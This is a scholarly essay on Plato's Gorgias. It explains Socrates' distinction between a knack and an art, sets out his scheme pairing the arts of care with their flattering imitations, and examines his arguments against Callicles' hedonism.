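# Flattery and genuine care in Plato's Gorgias: the distinction between a knack and an art

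## The dialogue, its speakers and its words for art and knack

The *Gorgias* is a dialogue by the Greek philosopher Plato about rhetoric, the skill of persuading people by speech, and about what sort of life is worth living. In it Socrates questions three men in turn: Gorgias, a celebrated teacher of rhetoric; Polus, his younger follower; and Callicles, an Athenian who wants a career in politics. Socrates begins by asking what Gorgias does. When Polus presses him for his own answer, Socrates says that rhetoric is a knack for gratifying an audience rather than an art, and he classes it with cookery as a branch of flattery. Teachers of rhetoric were still writing replies to this claim five centuries later.

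Plato probably wrote the dialogue in the 380s BC. No ancient author gives a year, so scholars date it by comparing it with other works. It almost certainly came before the *Republic*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus*. Gerard Pendrick reports in *Plato and Rhetorike* that most critics put it after *Against the Sophists*, a pamphlet by Isocrates, who ran a rival school in Athens. Plato sets the conversation a generation earlier, without much care about the date. Hobbs (1998), in *Callicles (late 5th century BC)*, places it between 430 and 405 BC. The range is wide because the speakers mention the death of Pericles, in 429, as recent, but also refer to events about twenty years later.

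"Socrates" here means the character in Plato's dialogues, as it does in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Rhetoric and Poetry* (2003). The historical Socrates left no writings, and Plato wrote no treatise in his own voice. Whether the historical Socrates held these views, and whether Plato held all of them, are separate questions.

### Speech in the courts and the Assembly

Athens had no public prosecutor and no professional judges. A citizen who wanted someone tried brought the case himself, and both parties spoke in person before a panel of ordinary citizens, often several hundred, chosen by lot. A speaker could pay a professional to write his speech, but he still had to deliver it himself. A water clock limited the speaking time, and a few hours of speeches could decide whether a man kept his property, his citizenship or his life. The panel then voted by secret ballot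 without discussing the case, and the loser could not appeal to a higher court.

The Assembly was larger, and it decided public policy. Any adult male citizen could attend, and several thousand commonly did. They listened to whoever chose to speak, then voted on war, treaties, taxes and public works. A politician had no organised party to support him and kept his influence by winning these votes. In W. R. M. Lamb's translation of Plato's *Gorgias* (1925), Gorgias points out that Athens owes its walls and harbours to the advice of the statesmen Themistocles and Pericles, not to the builders.

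Gorgias defines what he teaches as the ability to persuade judges in court, councillors in the council chamber and citizens in the Assembly, the places where the city made its decisions. He says this skill brings its owner freedom and rule over other people. Socrates objects that a speaker in such places cannot teach so many people about right and wrong in a short time, and Gorgias agrees that the audience gains belief without knowledge.

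### Gorgias, Polus and Callicles

Gorgias was a historical figure, a very famous man from Leontini in Sicily who taught for fees and made a great impression when he visited Athens as an envoy in 427 BC. Plato makes him courteous and a little vain. He has just given a display speech, offers to answer any question, and remarks that nobody has asked him a new one for many years. He defends the standing of his profession, maintaining that rhetoric is an art, and a fine one, and that its teacher is no more to blame when a pupil misuses it than a boxing coach would be if a pupil misused boxing.

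Polus also came from Sicily and had written a treatise on his subject. His name means "colt", and Socrates teases him for being young and skittish. Polus defends the power that rhetoric brings. He says that orators, like despots, can execute or banish anyone they please or seize his property, and he takes it as obvious that this power is good to have. He grants that justice is more admirable than injustice but thinks that injustice is more advantageous.

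Callicles is Gorgias' host. No source outside the dialogue mentions him, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on him, he may be Plato's invention, although Hobbs thinks he was probably real. His position is the most radical of the three. He argues that ordinary justice is a convention by which the many weak hold down the few strong. In his view, the superior man should by nature rule and have the larger share, and he should let his appetites grow as big as they can and then satisfy them. Callicles thinks philosophy is good for boys but disgraceful in grown men. He warns that if anyone took Socrates to court on a false charge, Socrates would stand there gaping and lose his life. Plato's first readers knew that an Athenian court had condemned Socrates to death in 399 BC.

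Polus complains that Gorgias got into trouble only because he was ashamed to say that an orator might know nothing about justice. Callicles later complains that Polus, too, gave way out of shame. Each man is more willing than the last to say openly what a career in persuasion may involve. Pendrick thinks Plato is criticizing a particular kind of schooling, in which teachers such as Gorgias and Polus offered apparently neutral training and so gave men like Callicles the tools of mass persuasion.

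The exchange about art and knack begins at 462b in the standard page numbering, and Gorgias' own admissions lead up to it. He claims to teach an art of persuasion whose subject is the just and the unjust, but says that the teacher is not at fault if a pupil uses it unjustly. Socrates asks whether the orator has to know what is just, or need only appear to know it before people who do not. Gorgias supposes that a pupil who lacked this knowledge would learn it from him. Socrates argues that just as a man who has learnt building is a builder, a man who has learnt what is just is just, and a just man never wishes to do wrong. On that reasoning no orator could misuse rhetoric, though Gorgias has said that some do. The step from knowing what is just to being just is open to doubt, but Gorgias does not challenge it. Polus breaks in angrily, and Socrates lets him choose between asking and answering.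 Polus asks what Socrates says rhetoric is, since Gorgias seems to be at a loss. Socrates replies that if Polus means what art it is, it is "none at all".

### The Greek vocabulary

Much of the argument depends on five Greek words, and English translators do not agree on how to render them.

| Greek | Ordinary sense | English versions |
|---|---|---|
| *techne* | a skilled practice with its own subject | art, craft, skill, expertise |
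| *empeiria* | what a person gains by trying things out | knack, experience, habitude |
| *tribe* | facility that comes from repetition | routine, practice, knack |
| *kolakeia* | winning favour by gratifying someone | flattery, pandering |
| *therapeia* | looking after someone or something | care, tendance, treatment, service |

The speakers apply *techne* to medicine, painting, arithmetic, geometry and even draughts, not just to the fine arts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne* notes that elsewhere Plato sometimes uses the word interchangeably with *episteme*, knowledge. Anyone who called an occupation a *techne* was granting that its practitioners knew something other people did not.

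The Greek word for rhetoric, *rhetorike*, implied that rhetoric was an art. It is an adjective with *techne* ("art") understood, so it means "the speaker's art", just as *iatrike* means "the doctor's art". Edward Schiappa, a historian of rhetoric, argued in the 1990s that Plato coined the term while writing the *Gorgias*. Pendrick replies that Socrates first uses it in the phrase "what is called rhetoric" (448d), which implies that people were already using the word. He also suggests that the phrase reflects Plato's refusal to accept rhetoric as an art. If he is right, Plato is already challenging the name well before Polus asks his question.

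Socrates went against common usage in refusing to call rhetoric and cookery arts, most plainly in the case of cookery. Socrates himself lists cooking among the arts in the conversations written up by Xenophon, another of his followers, and Plato's characters count it as an art in other dialogues. Sharples (1994), in *Plato on Democracy and Expertise*, remarks that cooks might well be indignant and that the claim looks highly implausible at first sight. Socrates is using the word more strictly than his contemporaries did, and he gives his reason a little later: someone with only a knack can give no account of the things they apply or of why those things work.

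*Empeiria* comes from a word for a trial or attempt, the same root that gives English "empirical", and it was not an insult. *Tribe* comes from the verb "to rub" and suggests a facility gained through constant use. Socrates joins the two at 463b, where Lamb translates them as "habitude or knack". His "knack" therefore stands for *tribe*, while most recent translators use "knack" for *empeiria* and "routine" for *tribe*.

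### Polus on experience

Socrates chose the word *empeiria* because Polus had used it. Near the start of the dialogue, Socrates' friend Chaerephon asks what art Gorgias practises, and Polus answers with a short set piece (448c). He says that people have discovered many arts through experience, and that experience makes our lives go by art while inexperience makes them go by chance. Different men share in different arts, the best men in the best ones, and Gorgias in the finest of all. James Nichols's translation of the *Gorgias* keeps the repeated sound of the Greek, with arts discovered "experimentally through experiences". In Benjamin Jowett's smoother version, in the Internet Classics Archive, the arts "have their origin in experience". Socrates complains that Polus has praised the art without saying what it is.

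The speech is polished, but it also contains a theory. It divides human activity into what is done by experience and art and what is done by inexperience and chance. By this theory, anyone who has practiced long enough to stop depending on luck has an art, or is at least on the way to one.

Socrates returns to this at 462b–c, where he tells Polus that rhetoric is the thing that "made art", according to a treatise by Polus that he has lately read. (The Greek could also mean a thing that Polus claims to have made into an art.) Polus does not see what he is referring to, so Socrates names it as *empeiria*, experience in producing gratification and pleasure. An English reader can easily miss that Socrates is repeating the noun from the first passage, because Lamb translates it as "experience" there and "habitude" here. Polus partly misses the point too. He takes Socrates to be describing an ability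 to please people and asks whether that is not a fine thing to have.

Socrates accepts Polus' premise but rejects his conclusion. He grants that orators learn from experience what pleases a crowd and do not succeed merely by luck, but he holds that such experience can continue for ever without becoming an art. This leaves room for a third condition between art and chance, in which a person regularly gets results without knowing why. Socrates does not refute the claim that arts grow out of experience, and he does not need to. Aristotle later quoted Polus' saying with approval in the *Metaphysics*, but still held that art is more than experience and begins when many experiences yield one general judgement about similar cases.

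### Flatterers and sycophants

*Kolakeia* is the behavior of a *kolax*, whom Athenian audiences knew from comedy as the hanger-on who praises a rich man's jokes in return for dinner. Eupolis won first prize in 421 BC with a play called *Flatterers*. The Greek noun is broader than the English "flattery", which mostly means compliments. Socrates counts as *kolakeia* any practice of gratifying people without regard to what is best for them, so a cook can engage in it without saying a word.

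The word for a flatterer in the *Gorgias* is *kolax*. The English word "sycophant" comes from a different Greek word, *sykophantes*, which in Athens was a term of abuse for a man who brought malicious charges for profit or threatened to bring them unless he was paid off. Athens attracted such men because it relied on private citizens to prosecute and in some cases gave a successful prosecutor part of the money. The parts of the word mean "fig" and "show", and one ancient story derives it from people who informed on illegal exporters of figs, though nobody knows whether the story is true. When Thrasymachus calls Socrates a *sykophantes* in the *Republic*, he is accusing him of twisting an opponent's words. In modern Greek the word still means a slanderer. English writers of the sixteenth century also used "sycophant" for an informer, and the sense of "toady" came later, perhaps because informers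 were thought to curry favour with the powerful. The accuser whom Callicles imagines dragging an innocent Socrates into court is close to a sycophant in the old sense.

### Care, and medicine as the model art

*Therapeia*, the last word in the table, could mean a groom's care of horses, a worshipper's service to the gods, a doctor's treatment of the sick, or paying court to someone. Late in the dialogue (521a), Socrates asks Callicles which *therapeia* of the city he recommends: to struggle with the Athenians, as a doctor would, to make them as good as possible, or to wait on them and give them what they enjoy. Because the word could mean either care or flattery, Socrates needed an example to distinguish them.

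Across Plato's dialogues, Socrates uses medicine as an example much more than any other art, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on *techne*. It appears almost at once in the *Gorgias*, when Chaerephon asks what Gorgias would be called if he had the skill of his brother Herodicus, a doctor. Medicine is a useful example because hardly anyone disputes that health is good, and the treatments of the time, including surgery and cautery, hurt so much that no patient could judge them by how they felt.

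Medicine's standing as an art was also disputed. About sixty medical works survive under the name of Hippocrates, a doctor of Socrates' generation. The reference article *Hippocrates of Cos* dates the great majority of them to the last decades of the fifth century and the first half of the fourth. Plato set the *Gorgias* in the earlier part of that period and wrote it in the later. Some of these works answer critics who denied that medicine was an art. The critics pointed to patients who died under treatment and attributed recoveries to luck. *On Ancient Medicine* replies that there are good doctors and bad ones, whereas if medicine did not exist and nothing had been discovered, all would be equally ignorant and chance would determine everything that happened to the sick. *La technicité de la médecine hippocratique et ses limites*, by Fischerová, places the medical texts within a wider fifth-century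 debate that opposed art to *tyche*, or chance, as Polus does in his set piece.

That defence rules out luck, but it would not satisfy Socrates, because the difference between good and bad cooks, or good and bad speakers, is not chance either. Not all doctors shared his low opinion of experience. *On Ancient Medicine* traces the art of medicine back to people who learnt, through long trial, to boil, bake and mix raw foods until these agreed with the human body. It therefore finds the origin of medicine in cookery, which Socrates treats as medicine's counterfeit.

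## The four arts of care and their four imitations

Socrates counts cosmetics and sophistry as branches of flattery, along with rhetoric and cookery. Sophistry was the trade of the paid teachers who professed to make people good. Socrates tells Gorgias that flattery calls for a shrewd, bold person with a gift for handling people (463a–b). When Polus asks which branch rhetoric is, Socrates answers that it is an image of a part of politics (463d). Gorgias admits that he does not understand, so Socrates explains his answer by setting out the scheme of arts and imitations.

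### Being well and looking well

Gorgias briefly takes over the answering and makes three admissions (464a). People have a body and a soul, each can be in good condition, and each can seem to be in good condition when it is not. Plato illustrates the last point only for the body. Many people look well but are not, and hardly anyone except a doctor or an athletic trainer would notice. Gorgias also accepts Socrates' claim that something makes both the body and the soul seem to be in good condition without improving their real condition.

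That step goes further than the example. A man may look healthy only because his disease has not shown itself yet, and not because anyone has worked on his appearance. Socrates needs practices that produce the appearance of health. He needs them for the soul too, but there he gives no example and names no expert who could tell apparent health from real health. A sick man will collapse on the running track however well he looks, but Socrates does not say what the equivalent would be for a soul.

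Socrates also has not said what good condition consists in. Samuel Oliveira makes this point in an essay in Carvalho and Fidalgo's collection *Plato's Gorgias* (2016), where he calls good condition a formal notion that people can fill in differently. Someone could accept everything Socrates has said so far and still hold that a soul is in good condition when it is enjoying itself. Oliveira thinks orators assume this without noticing.

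### Two pairs of arts

Socrates assigns one art to the soul and calls it politics. He has no single name for the care of the body, but he divides it into gymnastics and medicine. He likewise divides politics into legislation, which corresponds to gymnastics, and justice, which corresponds to medicine. "Justice" here means the art a good judge uses in dealing with wrongdoers. Lamb explains this in a note, and he translates the word as "judicature" when Socrates returns to the scheme at 520b.

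Socrates says that medicine and gymnastics overlap, because both deal with the body, and that justice and legislation overlap in the same way. He adds that the members of each pair still differ, but does not explain how. The natural explanation is that gymnastics and legislation keep a thing in order, while medicine and justice correct it. Exercise keeps a healthy body strong, and medicine treats it when it is sick. Similarly, good laws train the citizens, and a court deals with those who have gone wrong. The historian George Grote describes the parallel along these lines in *Plato, and the Other Companions of Sokrates*, where the lawgiver does for the mind what the trainer does for the body, and the judge corresponds to the doctor. This reading also fits 520b, where Socrates ranks legislation above judicature and gymnastics above medicine. He gives no reason, but the ranking makes sense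 if staying well is better than needing a cure.

Socrates says that all four arts always look after the body or the soul with a view to what is best for it. Few Athenians would have disputed this as a description of medicine, but it was a much stranger description of politics, since Gorgias had just been talking about walls, harbours and power over other people. Socrates offers no argument for it at this point, but he needs it, because if politics is about harbours, a speaker who gets them built is practising the real art rather than an imitation of it.

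### How flattery gets in

Socrates next personifies flattery as a villain (464c–d). Flattery notices the four arts, divides itself into four, creeps into each art and pretends to be it. It has no concern for what is best. It baits foolish people with the pleasure of the moment and tricks them into valuing flattery above everything else.

Socrates specifies that flattery works by guessing, without knowledge. The Greek verb for guessing is related to a word for a target, and as Oliveira notes, the adjective formed from it can mean "good at hitting the mark" as well as "good at guessing". A flatterer in Socrates' sense may guess right nearly every time. For example, a cook who has watched which dishes come back empty has a very good idea of what to serve tomorrow.

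The Greek verb for creeping in means "to go under", and Greek writers also used it for an actor taking on a part. E. R. Dodds, whose commentary Oliveira follows here, interpreted 465b in the same way, as saying that cookery "wears the mask of medicine". The standard Greek dictionary had explained the phrase as meaning that cookery is subordinate to medicine, which would make the cook the doctor's assistant. Dodds' reading fits the context better, because flattery has just disguised itself.

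The complete scheme has eight members:

| What the practice deals with | Art of care | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the body in order | gymnastics | cosmetics |
| Correcting the body | medicine | cookery |
| Keeping the soul in order | legislation | sophistry |
| Correcting the soul | justice | rhetoric |

To save time, Socrates offers to put this "like a geometer", and Plato gives him two proportions (465c):

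cosmetics : gymnastics = sophistry : legislation

cookery : medicine = rhetoric : justice

Each side of the equals sign relates an imitation to the art it passes for. Greek geometers also allowed the two middle terms of a proportion to be swapped. Doing this to the second line gives cookery : rhetoric = medicine : justice, so cookery corresponds to rhetoric as the body's art of correction, medicine, corresponds to the soul's, justice. Socrates finishes with much the same thought when he calls rhetoric the counterpart, in the soul, of cookery in the body.

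### The four pairings

Cosmetics is the easiest case. It uses shapes, colours, polish and dress to imitate the good colour and figure that training produces by making the body fit. Socrates complains that people who rely on it neglect the beauty they could have gained through exercise, so the harm comes from giving up exercise. The Roman teacher of rhetoric Quintilian, in *Institutio Oratoria* (translated in 1920), uses the example of slave-dealers, who painted slaves to improve their complexions and fattened them to make them look robust. This example makes the fraud plainer because the buyer pays for strength the slaves do not have.

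The cook imitates the doctor's authority, since food does not look like health in the way that rouge looks like a healthy complexion. Greek doctors treated many complaints by regulating what the patient ate, so doctors and cooks worked with the same materials. Socrates says that the cook pretends to know which foods are best for the body, but in Grote's paraphrase the cook knows only which food is agreeable. Socrates adds that if children had to judge between the two, the doctor would starve.

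Rhetoric belongs with justice because both are practiced in the courtroom. For Socrates, a good judge finds out whether a man has done wrong and, if he has, corrects him with punishment, which Socrates later compares to a painful cure. The orator also speaks about what is just and unjust, but he tells the jurors what they will enjoy hearing. If he does this well, they go home believing they have done justice, even when their verdict is bad.

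Socrates says much less about sophistry and legislation. A lawgiver lays down how citizens ought to live, and a sophist offered to teach people how to live, so both claimed to shape character before anything had gone wrong. This is the only one of the four pairings for which Socrates suggests a simple way to detect the imitation. Late in the dialogue, he points out that a running coach has to arrange his payment in advance, because a pupil can learn to run fast and still be a cheat. Someone who really removed injustice from his pupils could leave the payment to them, since they would no longer cheat. A sophist who complains that his pupils have wronged him is therefore admitting that his teaching did not work (519c–520e).

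Socrates also says that people mix up sophists and orators (465c). They are close neighbours and deal with the same subjects, so they do not know what to make of each other, and nobody else knows what to make of them. We would expect this if legislation and justice overlap too. Heindorf, an early editor, also took the confusion to be between sophist and orator. Grote later thought Plato meant that people confuse the sophist with the lawgiver and the orator with the judge, because Socrates goes straight on to imagine people confusing cookery with medicine. Heindorf is probably right, because at 520a Socrates tells Callicles that sophist and orator are the same thing, or nearly, and adds that he has already said so to Polus. Callicles admires orators and has just called the sophists worthless, but Socrates ranks sophistry as finer than oratory, just as legislation is finer than judicature.

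### An image of a part of politics

When Socrates defines rhetoric as the image of a part of politics, which puzzled Gorgias, the part he means is justice. The Greek word for "image" is *eidolon*, which Lamb translates as "semblance" and Quintilian translated into Latin as *simulacrum*. Oliveira distinguishes this from an ordinary likeness. A portrait of a doctor reminds people of the doctor without taking the doctor's place. An *eidolon* in Socrates' sense does take the place of the original, and it can do so only while people fail to see that it is an image.

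This explains why he thinks rhetoric is so harmful. When juries vote for the most enjoyable speech, citizens think they already have justice and so have no reason to look for it, whereas if they had no courts, they would know they lacked justice and might try to establish it.

### What a Greek cook made

Several English versions have Socrates compare rhetoric to pastry baking. Möbus argues in *Socrates on Cookery and Rhetoric* that this is a mistranslation, and that it has also misled people about rhetoric. The Greek word is *opsopoiia*, the making of *opson*. A typical Greek meal was a staple, usually barley bread or cakes, with a drink and some *opson*, which meant anything people ate with the bread. In the *Republic* Socrates lists salt, olives, cheese, boiled roots and vegetables. Elsewhere the word covers onions and all sorts of fish. "Relish" is probably the nearest English word, if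 it can include the main course.

Möbus takes some of her evidence from a dinner party in Xenophon's *Memorabilia*, where one of the guests is eating the relish by itself. Socrates asks the company what makes a man an *opsophagos*, a relish-eater. Eating relish is not enough, he says, since everyone eats it with bread when there is some. The others agree that the name fits a man who eats it without bread, for pleasure and not because he is in training. Socrates would also include a man who eats a lot of relish with a little bread. The guest hears this and takes some bread, and Socrates tells the others to watch whether he treats the bread as his relish or the relish as his bread. The joke works because relish was an ordinary part of dinner that a greedy man could make his main food.

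At 518b of the *Gorgias*, Plato mentions three men known for their food or drink: Thearion the baker; Mithaikos, who wrote a book on Sicilian cookery; and Sarambus the vintner. Thearion supplies the loaves and Mithaikos the tasty dishes, so Socrates does not mean baking when he talks about cookery. Only part of one recipe from Mithaikos' book survives, for a kind of fish called *tainia*, because a later writer, Athenaeus, quoted it.

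Möbus argues that the translation changes the point of the comparison. People can live without pastry, so if speeches were like pastry, Socrates might be advising Athens to give them up. But nobody can live on bread without relish, and a democracy that decides by debate cannot do without speeches. She concludes that relishes and speeches are necessary and harmless in themselves, and that people can make and consume them well or badly. On her reading, Socrates attacks the professionals who aim to give as much pleasure as possible and don't care how they affect the customer.

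She seems clearly right about the word. Her conclusion about rhetoric is less certain, because Socrates never says in this passage that people need relishes, and he calls cookery flattery without making an exception for careful cooks. Her best support comes much later in the dialogue, at 517e–518a, where Socrates says that medicine and gymnastics should govern occupations such as baking and cooking and use their products, since only those two arts include knowledge of which food and drink is good for the body. A doctor who uses a cook's dishes must think that some of them are worth eating. This doesn't show whether a pleasant speech could help to cure a soul in the same way.

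### Does a cook pose as a doctor?

One objection is that cooks do not claim to be doctors, and people hire them because they want a good dinner. Möbus mentions the suggestion that as demand for private chefs grew in Athens, chefs became proud of their profession and tried to liken it to medicine. The boastful chef did become a stock character in comedy, though she warns that we cannot tell how far such writing reflects real life. Even if some cooks did boast in this way, that would not be enough to support Socrates' claim, because he makes the pretence part of what cookery is.

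At 517d–e Socrates gives a milder account. It is understandable, he says, that a baker, cook, weaver or shoemaker and his neighbours think he looks after the body, if they do not know that there is an art of gymnastics and medicine that really does. In this version the cook honestly makes the same mistake as his customers. This is easier to believe than the story of flattery in disguise, but it weakens the charge against cooking, because weavers and shoemakers make the mistake too and are hardly flatterers. Socrates even counts cooking here among the "arts" that medicine should govern, although he had told Polus that it was not an art.

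The accusation suits orators much better than cooks. Gorgias claimed that an orator will persuade a crowd better than any craftsman, even on the craftsman's own subject. Socrates replied that rhetoric must then be a device for making people who lack knowledge think the orator knows more than those who have it (459b–c). The orator's borrowed authority therefore comes from Gorgias' own description of his work, whereas Socrates himself supplies the claim he attributes to the cook.

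The analogy is weaker when we ask who suffers. A man who prefers the cook to the doctor gets both the pleasure and the illness, but at a trial the jurors get the pleasure while the defendant's soul needs correction. He may be acquitted and be no better than before. Socrates could reply that the jurors also grow worse by voting for whatever they enjoy, but that harm is separate from the defendant's. The scheme also has no obvious place for speeches in the Assembly, which Gorgias had included in his definition of rhetoric. Those speeches are mostly about what the city should do next, and they involve no wrongdoer to correct.

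### A classification or an argument?

We can use a proportion between numbers to find an unknown one. If 2 is to 3 as 4 is to some number, that number must be 6. We cannot work out what rhetoric is in the same way, because to write down the second of Socrates' proportions we must already believe that rhetoric stands to justice as cookery stands to medicine. Polus does not believe this. The proportions summarize Socrates' view, but they are no reason for Polus to accept it. Socrates seems aware of this. He begins by saying that he will try to express what rhetoric appears to him to be, and that Polus will refute him if he is wrong. He later offers to give his reasons if Polus disputes what he has said.

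Those reasons would have to support two charges that he makes at 464e–465a. The first is that rhetoric is a disgrace because it aims at the pleasant and ignores the best, and the second is that it is not an art because it has no account of the things it applies. Either could be true without the other. A confectioner might understand the chemistry of sugar and not care about his customers' teeth, while an old family remedy may do people good although nobody in the family can explain how it works.

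Grote points out that in Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates treats medicine as falling short of a true art, much closer to the experience and guesswork that he attributes to cookery in the *Gorgias*. If doctors also guess, knowledge alone cannot separate medicine from cookery, and the distinction depends more on the claim that doctors aim at the patient's good.

Defenders of rhetoric have often asked which rhetoric Socrates is talking about. Quintilian thought Plato was condemning only the rhetoric of Plato's own day. He complained that most people knew the *Gorgias* only from a few clumsy excerpts and so believed that Plato did not regard rhetoric as an art. His evidence includes the conclusion, at the end of the argument with Gorgias, that an orator must be just. This is weak support, because Socrates reaches that conclusion by using Gorgias' own admissions against him. Quintilian also makes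 a mistake in summarising the scheme, counting medicine and gymnastics as parts of politics.

Aelius Aristides, a Greek orator of the second century AD, quoted the passage from 463a to 465c before replying to it at length. Flinterman, in *'… largely fictions …'*, reports Aristides' argument that refusing to call an activity an art need not mean thinking less of it. That may make it less damaging to deny that oratory is an art, but it doesn't answer the charge of flattery. Aristides answers that charge in a passage translated in Sententiae Antiquae's *Judging on Aspiration not Failure*. When people use philosophy as an excuse and turn into scoundrels, he says, we conclude that they have failed at philosophy, and we should judge speakers who wheedle or abuse in the same way. Socrates would ask why speakers who have failed at oratory do so well in court.

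*The Mistranslation of Rhētorikē*, a 2024 University of Washington dissertation, argues that the passage itself leaves room for a better rhetoric. It claims that the adjective *rhetorike* can imply "practice" as well as "art", and that Socrates condemns only the practice here. This reading has some support, since Socrates admits at 462e–463a that he does not know whether what he calls rhetoric is what Gorgias practises. But he has just told Polus that rhetoric is no art at all, and he does not mention a better kind until he is talking to Callicles.

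Quintilian and Aristides both accept that pleasing people is different from doing them good, but Callicles denies this later in the *Gorgias*. If pleasure is the good, then a soul is in good condition when it is enjoying itself, and a cook who gives people more pleasure than a doctor also takes better care of them. Socrates has to show that pleasure is not the good before his scheme can count against rhetoric.

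## Why the pleasant is not the good

Socrates' contrast between the cook and the doctor holds only if the pleasant differs from the good. Seregin (2015), in *Two Arguments against Hedonism in Plato's Gorgias*, notes that Socrates already assumes this difference in his scheme of arts and imitations, long before he argues for it. Polus never contests the assumption, and at 475a he even praises Socrates for defining what is fine by pleasure and good, which treats them as two things. Callicles is the first to deny the difference. Socrates tries to win him over with images, and when that fails he offers two formal arguments.

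### What Callicles believes

The discussion of pleasure grows out of Callicles' political claim that superior men should have more than other people. Socrates asks what they should have more of, and whether the best weaver should wear the biggest coat and the best shoemaker the largest shoes. Callicles answers impatiently that he means men who understand public affairs and are brave enough to carry out their plans. Socrates then asks whether these rulers also rule themselves, by controlling their own pleasures and desires. Callicles calls people who do that simpletons.

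Callicles argues at 491e–492c that a man who wants to live rightly should let his desires grow as strong as possible and use his courage and intelligence to satisfy them. Most people cannot do this, he says, so they hide their shame at their weakness by calling self-indulgence disgraceful and praising temperance and justice. For a king's son, or a man able to seize absolute power, nothing could be worse than temperance, because he would be submitting to other people's talk when he was free to enjoy everything. Callicles concludes that luxury, licence and liberty are virtue and happiness if a man has the force to back them up.

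Socrates compliments Callicles on saying openly what others think but do not like to say (492d). Chafets (2021), in *The Good and Its Guises*, also treats Callicles as typical, and uses his confusion of pleasure with virtue to explain how orators succeed. People who enjoy a speech believe the speaker knows how to make them better, just as diners who enjoy a dish think the cook knows what is best for their bodies. If Chafets is right, Socrates is now arguing with the kind of person flattery deceives.

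Callicles commits himself to hedonism, the view that pleasure is the good, only at 495a, when Socrates asks whether the pleasant and the good are the same. Callicles says they are, so that he will not contradict himself. He also agrees that knowledge and courage are different from each other and from the good, which will cause him trouble later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on him suggests that he accepts hedonism to get rid of temperance, and that he cares less about pleasure itself than about pursuing it intensely and extravagantly. Roberts argues that Socrates only seems to have forgotten Callicles' earlier critique by this stage, and is answering it indirectly.

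### The jars and the itch

Before Callicles commits himself, Socrates asks whether it is wrong to say that people who want nothing are happy. Callicles replies that stones and corpses would then be happiest. Socrates answers with a fable he says he heard from a wise man (493a–c). In it, we are now dead, and the body is our tomb. The part of the soul that has desires is a jar, a pun on the Greek words for "jar" (*pithos*) and "easily persuaded" (*pithanos*). In foolish people the jar leaks, and in Hades they carry water to it in a sieve. The sieve is the foolish person's soul, which is too unreliable and forgetful to hold anything. Socrates admits that the fable is rather absurd, and Callicles remains unconvinced.

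Socrates tries again with a second image from the same school (493d–494a). Two men each own many jars for wine, honey, milk and other things that are scarce and hard to get. One man's jars are sound, and once he has filled them he gives them no more thought. The other man's jars are leaky and rotten, so he has to keep filling them day and night or suffer extreme distress. O'Reilly (2019), in *Planning for Pleasure*, argues that Plato deliberately included both images because together they make a point that neither would make alone. On this reading, the problem is partly bodily pleasures and partly a soul that damages its own ability to think by constantly feeding the appetite. That would explain the sieve, which appears only in the first image.

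Callicles replies that the man with full jars has no pleasure left and lives like a stone. He says a pleasant life consists in having as much as possible flow in. Socrates answers that a great deal must then flow out too, so the holes must be large. He compares this to the life of a plover, a bird that, according to a note in Lamb's translation, drinks water and then ejects it.

Socrates and Callicles agree that one owner has finished filling his jars and that the other never will, but they disagree about whether finishing is good. The image cannot settle this, since anyone who envies the man with the full jars already prefers contentment to enjoyment. It does show Callicles that his way of life involves hard work, and distress whenever supplies run short. In response, Callicles describes pleasure as something flowing in, which implies that there is a lack for it to fill. Socrates will rely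 on this in his first argument.

Next Socrates asks whether a man with an itch, who can scratch as much as he likes, could spend a happy life scratching. Callicles calls Socrates a stump-orator, but agrees that the man would live pleasantly and therefore happily. Socrates asks whether it matters if the man scratches only his head, and brings up men who took the passive part in sex with other men. Athenians assumed that such men were prostitutes and denied them citizens' rights. Callicles asks Socrates whether he is not ashamed to raise such topics.

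These cases test Callicles better than the jars did. Someone who says that every kind of enjoyment makes a person happy has to accept each of them or retract the claim. Jenks (2007), in *The Sounds of Silence*, reports that the Plato scholar Charles Kahn considers the last example enough to defeat Callicles. Jenks disagrees, because Callicles' distaste and the political disadvantages of such a life do not show that the pleasure is bad. A hedonist who cared nothing for reputation could say that these men are happy, but Callicles cannot comfortably say so because he wants a career in Athenian politics.

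John Beversluis complains that Socrates has pushed Callicles into a parody of his own view. The complaint has some merit, since Socrates accuses Callicles of speaking against his convictions (495a). Jenks replies that Callicles would be a different character if he did not hold that pleasure is the good. In any case, Callicles insists that he means it, and Socrates agrees to examine the claim as his serious opinion.

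### Pleasure and pain at the same time

Plato gives the first argument at 495e–497d. It has nine steps:

1. Faring well and faring badly are opposite conditions.
2. Such conditions exclude each other, as health and disease do. A man's eyes are not diseased and healthy at once, and when he gets rid of the disease he does not get rid of health along with it. Strength and weakness, and speed and slowness, also come and go in turn.
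3. So good things and happiness, and their opposites, come and go in turn too.
4. So if a person can have two things together and lose them together, those two things are not the good and the bad.
5. Hunger, thirst and every other want or desire are painful.
6. Drinking when thirsty is pleasant.
7. So a man who drinks when he is thirsty feels pleasure and pain at the same time and in the same place, whether in his body or his soul.
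8. When his thirst stops, the pleasure of drinking stops with it.
9. So pleasure is not the same as the good, and pain is not the same as the bad.

Callicles says he cannot follow these subtleties and complains that Socrates keeps asking petty questions. He goes on answering only because Gorgias wants to hear the argument finished.

Seregin thinks the argument fails because of what it says about opposites. Socrates reasons that faring well and faring badly cannot occur together because they are opposites. But pleasure and pain also look like opposites, and Socrates called them opposites when talking to Polus (475a). If opposites cannot occur together, then the thirsty man cannot feel pleasure and pain at once. Socrates could avoid this by denying that pleasure and pain are opposites, but that would contradict what he told Polus.

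E. R. Dodds thought Plato was making a simpler point that did not depend on a rule about opposites. Pleasure can occur together with pain, but good cannot occur together with bad, so pleasure is not the good. Dodds suspected that Plato had not yet worked out the logic of opposites. Seregin answers that without a rule about opposites, a hedonist has no reason to agree that good and bad exclude each other. For the hedonist, good is pleasure and bad is pain, so a man drinking when thirsty is well off and badly off at once.

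A hedonist could also reject what Socrates says about thirst, because a man may stop suffering from thirst as soon as he starts to drink. Epicurus, himself a hedonist, held that pleasure and pain cannot be present together. Jenks points out that Plato himself may have changed his mind. In the *Phaedo*, Socrates rubs his leg after his chain is removed and remarks that a man does not feel pleasure and pain together, although if he gets one, he nearly always gets the other too.

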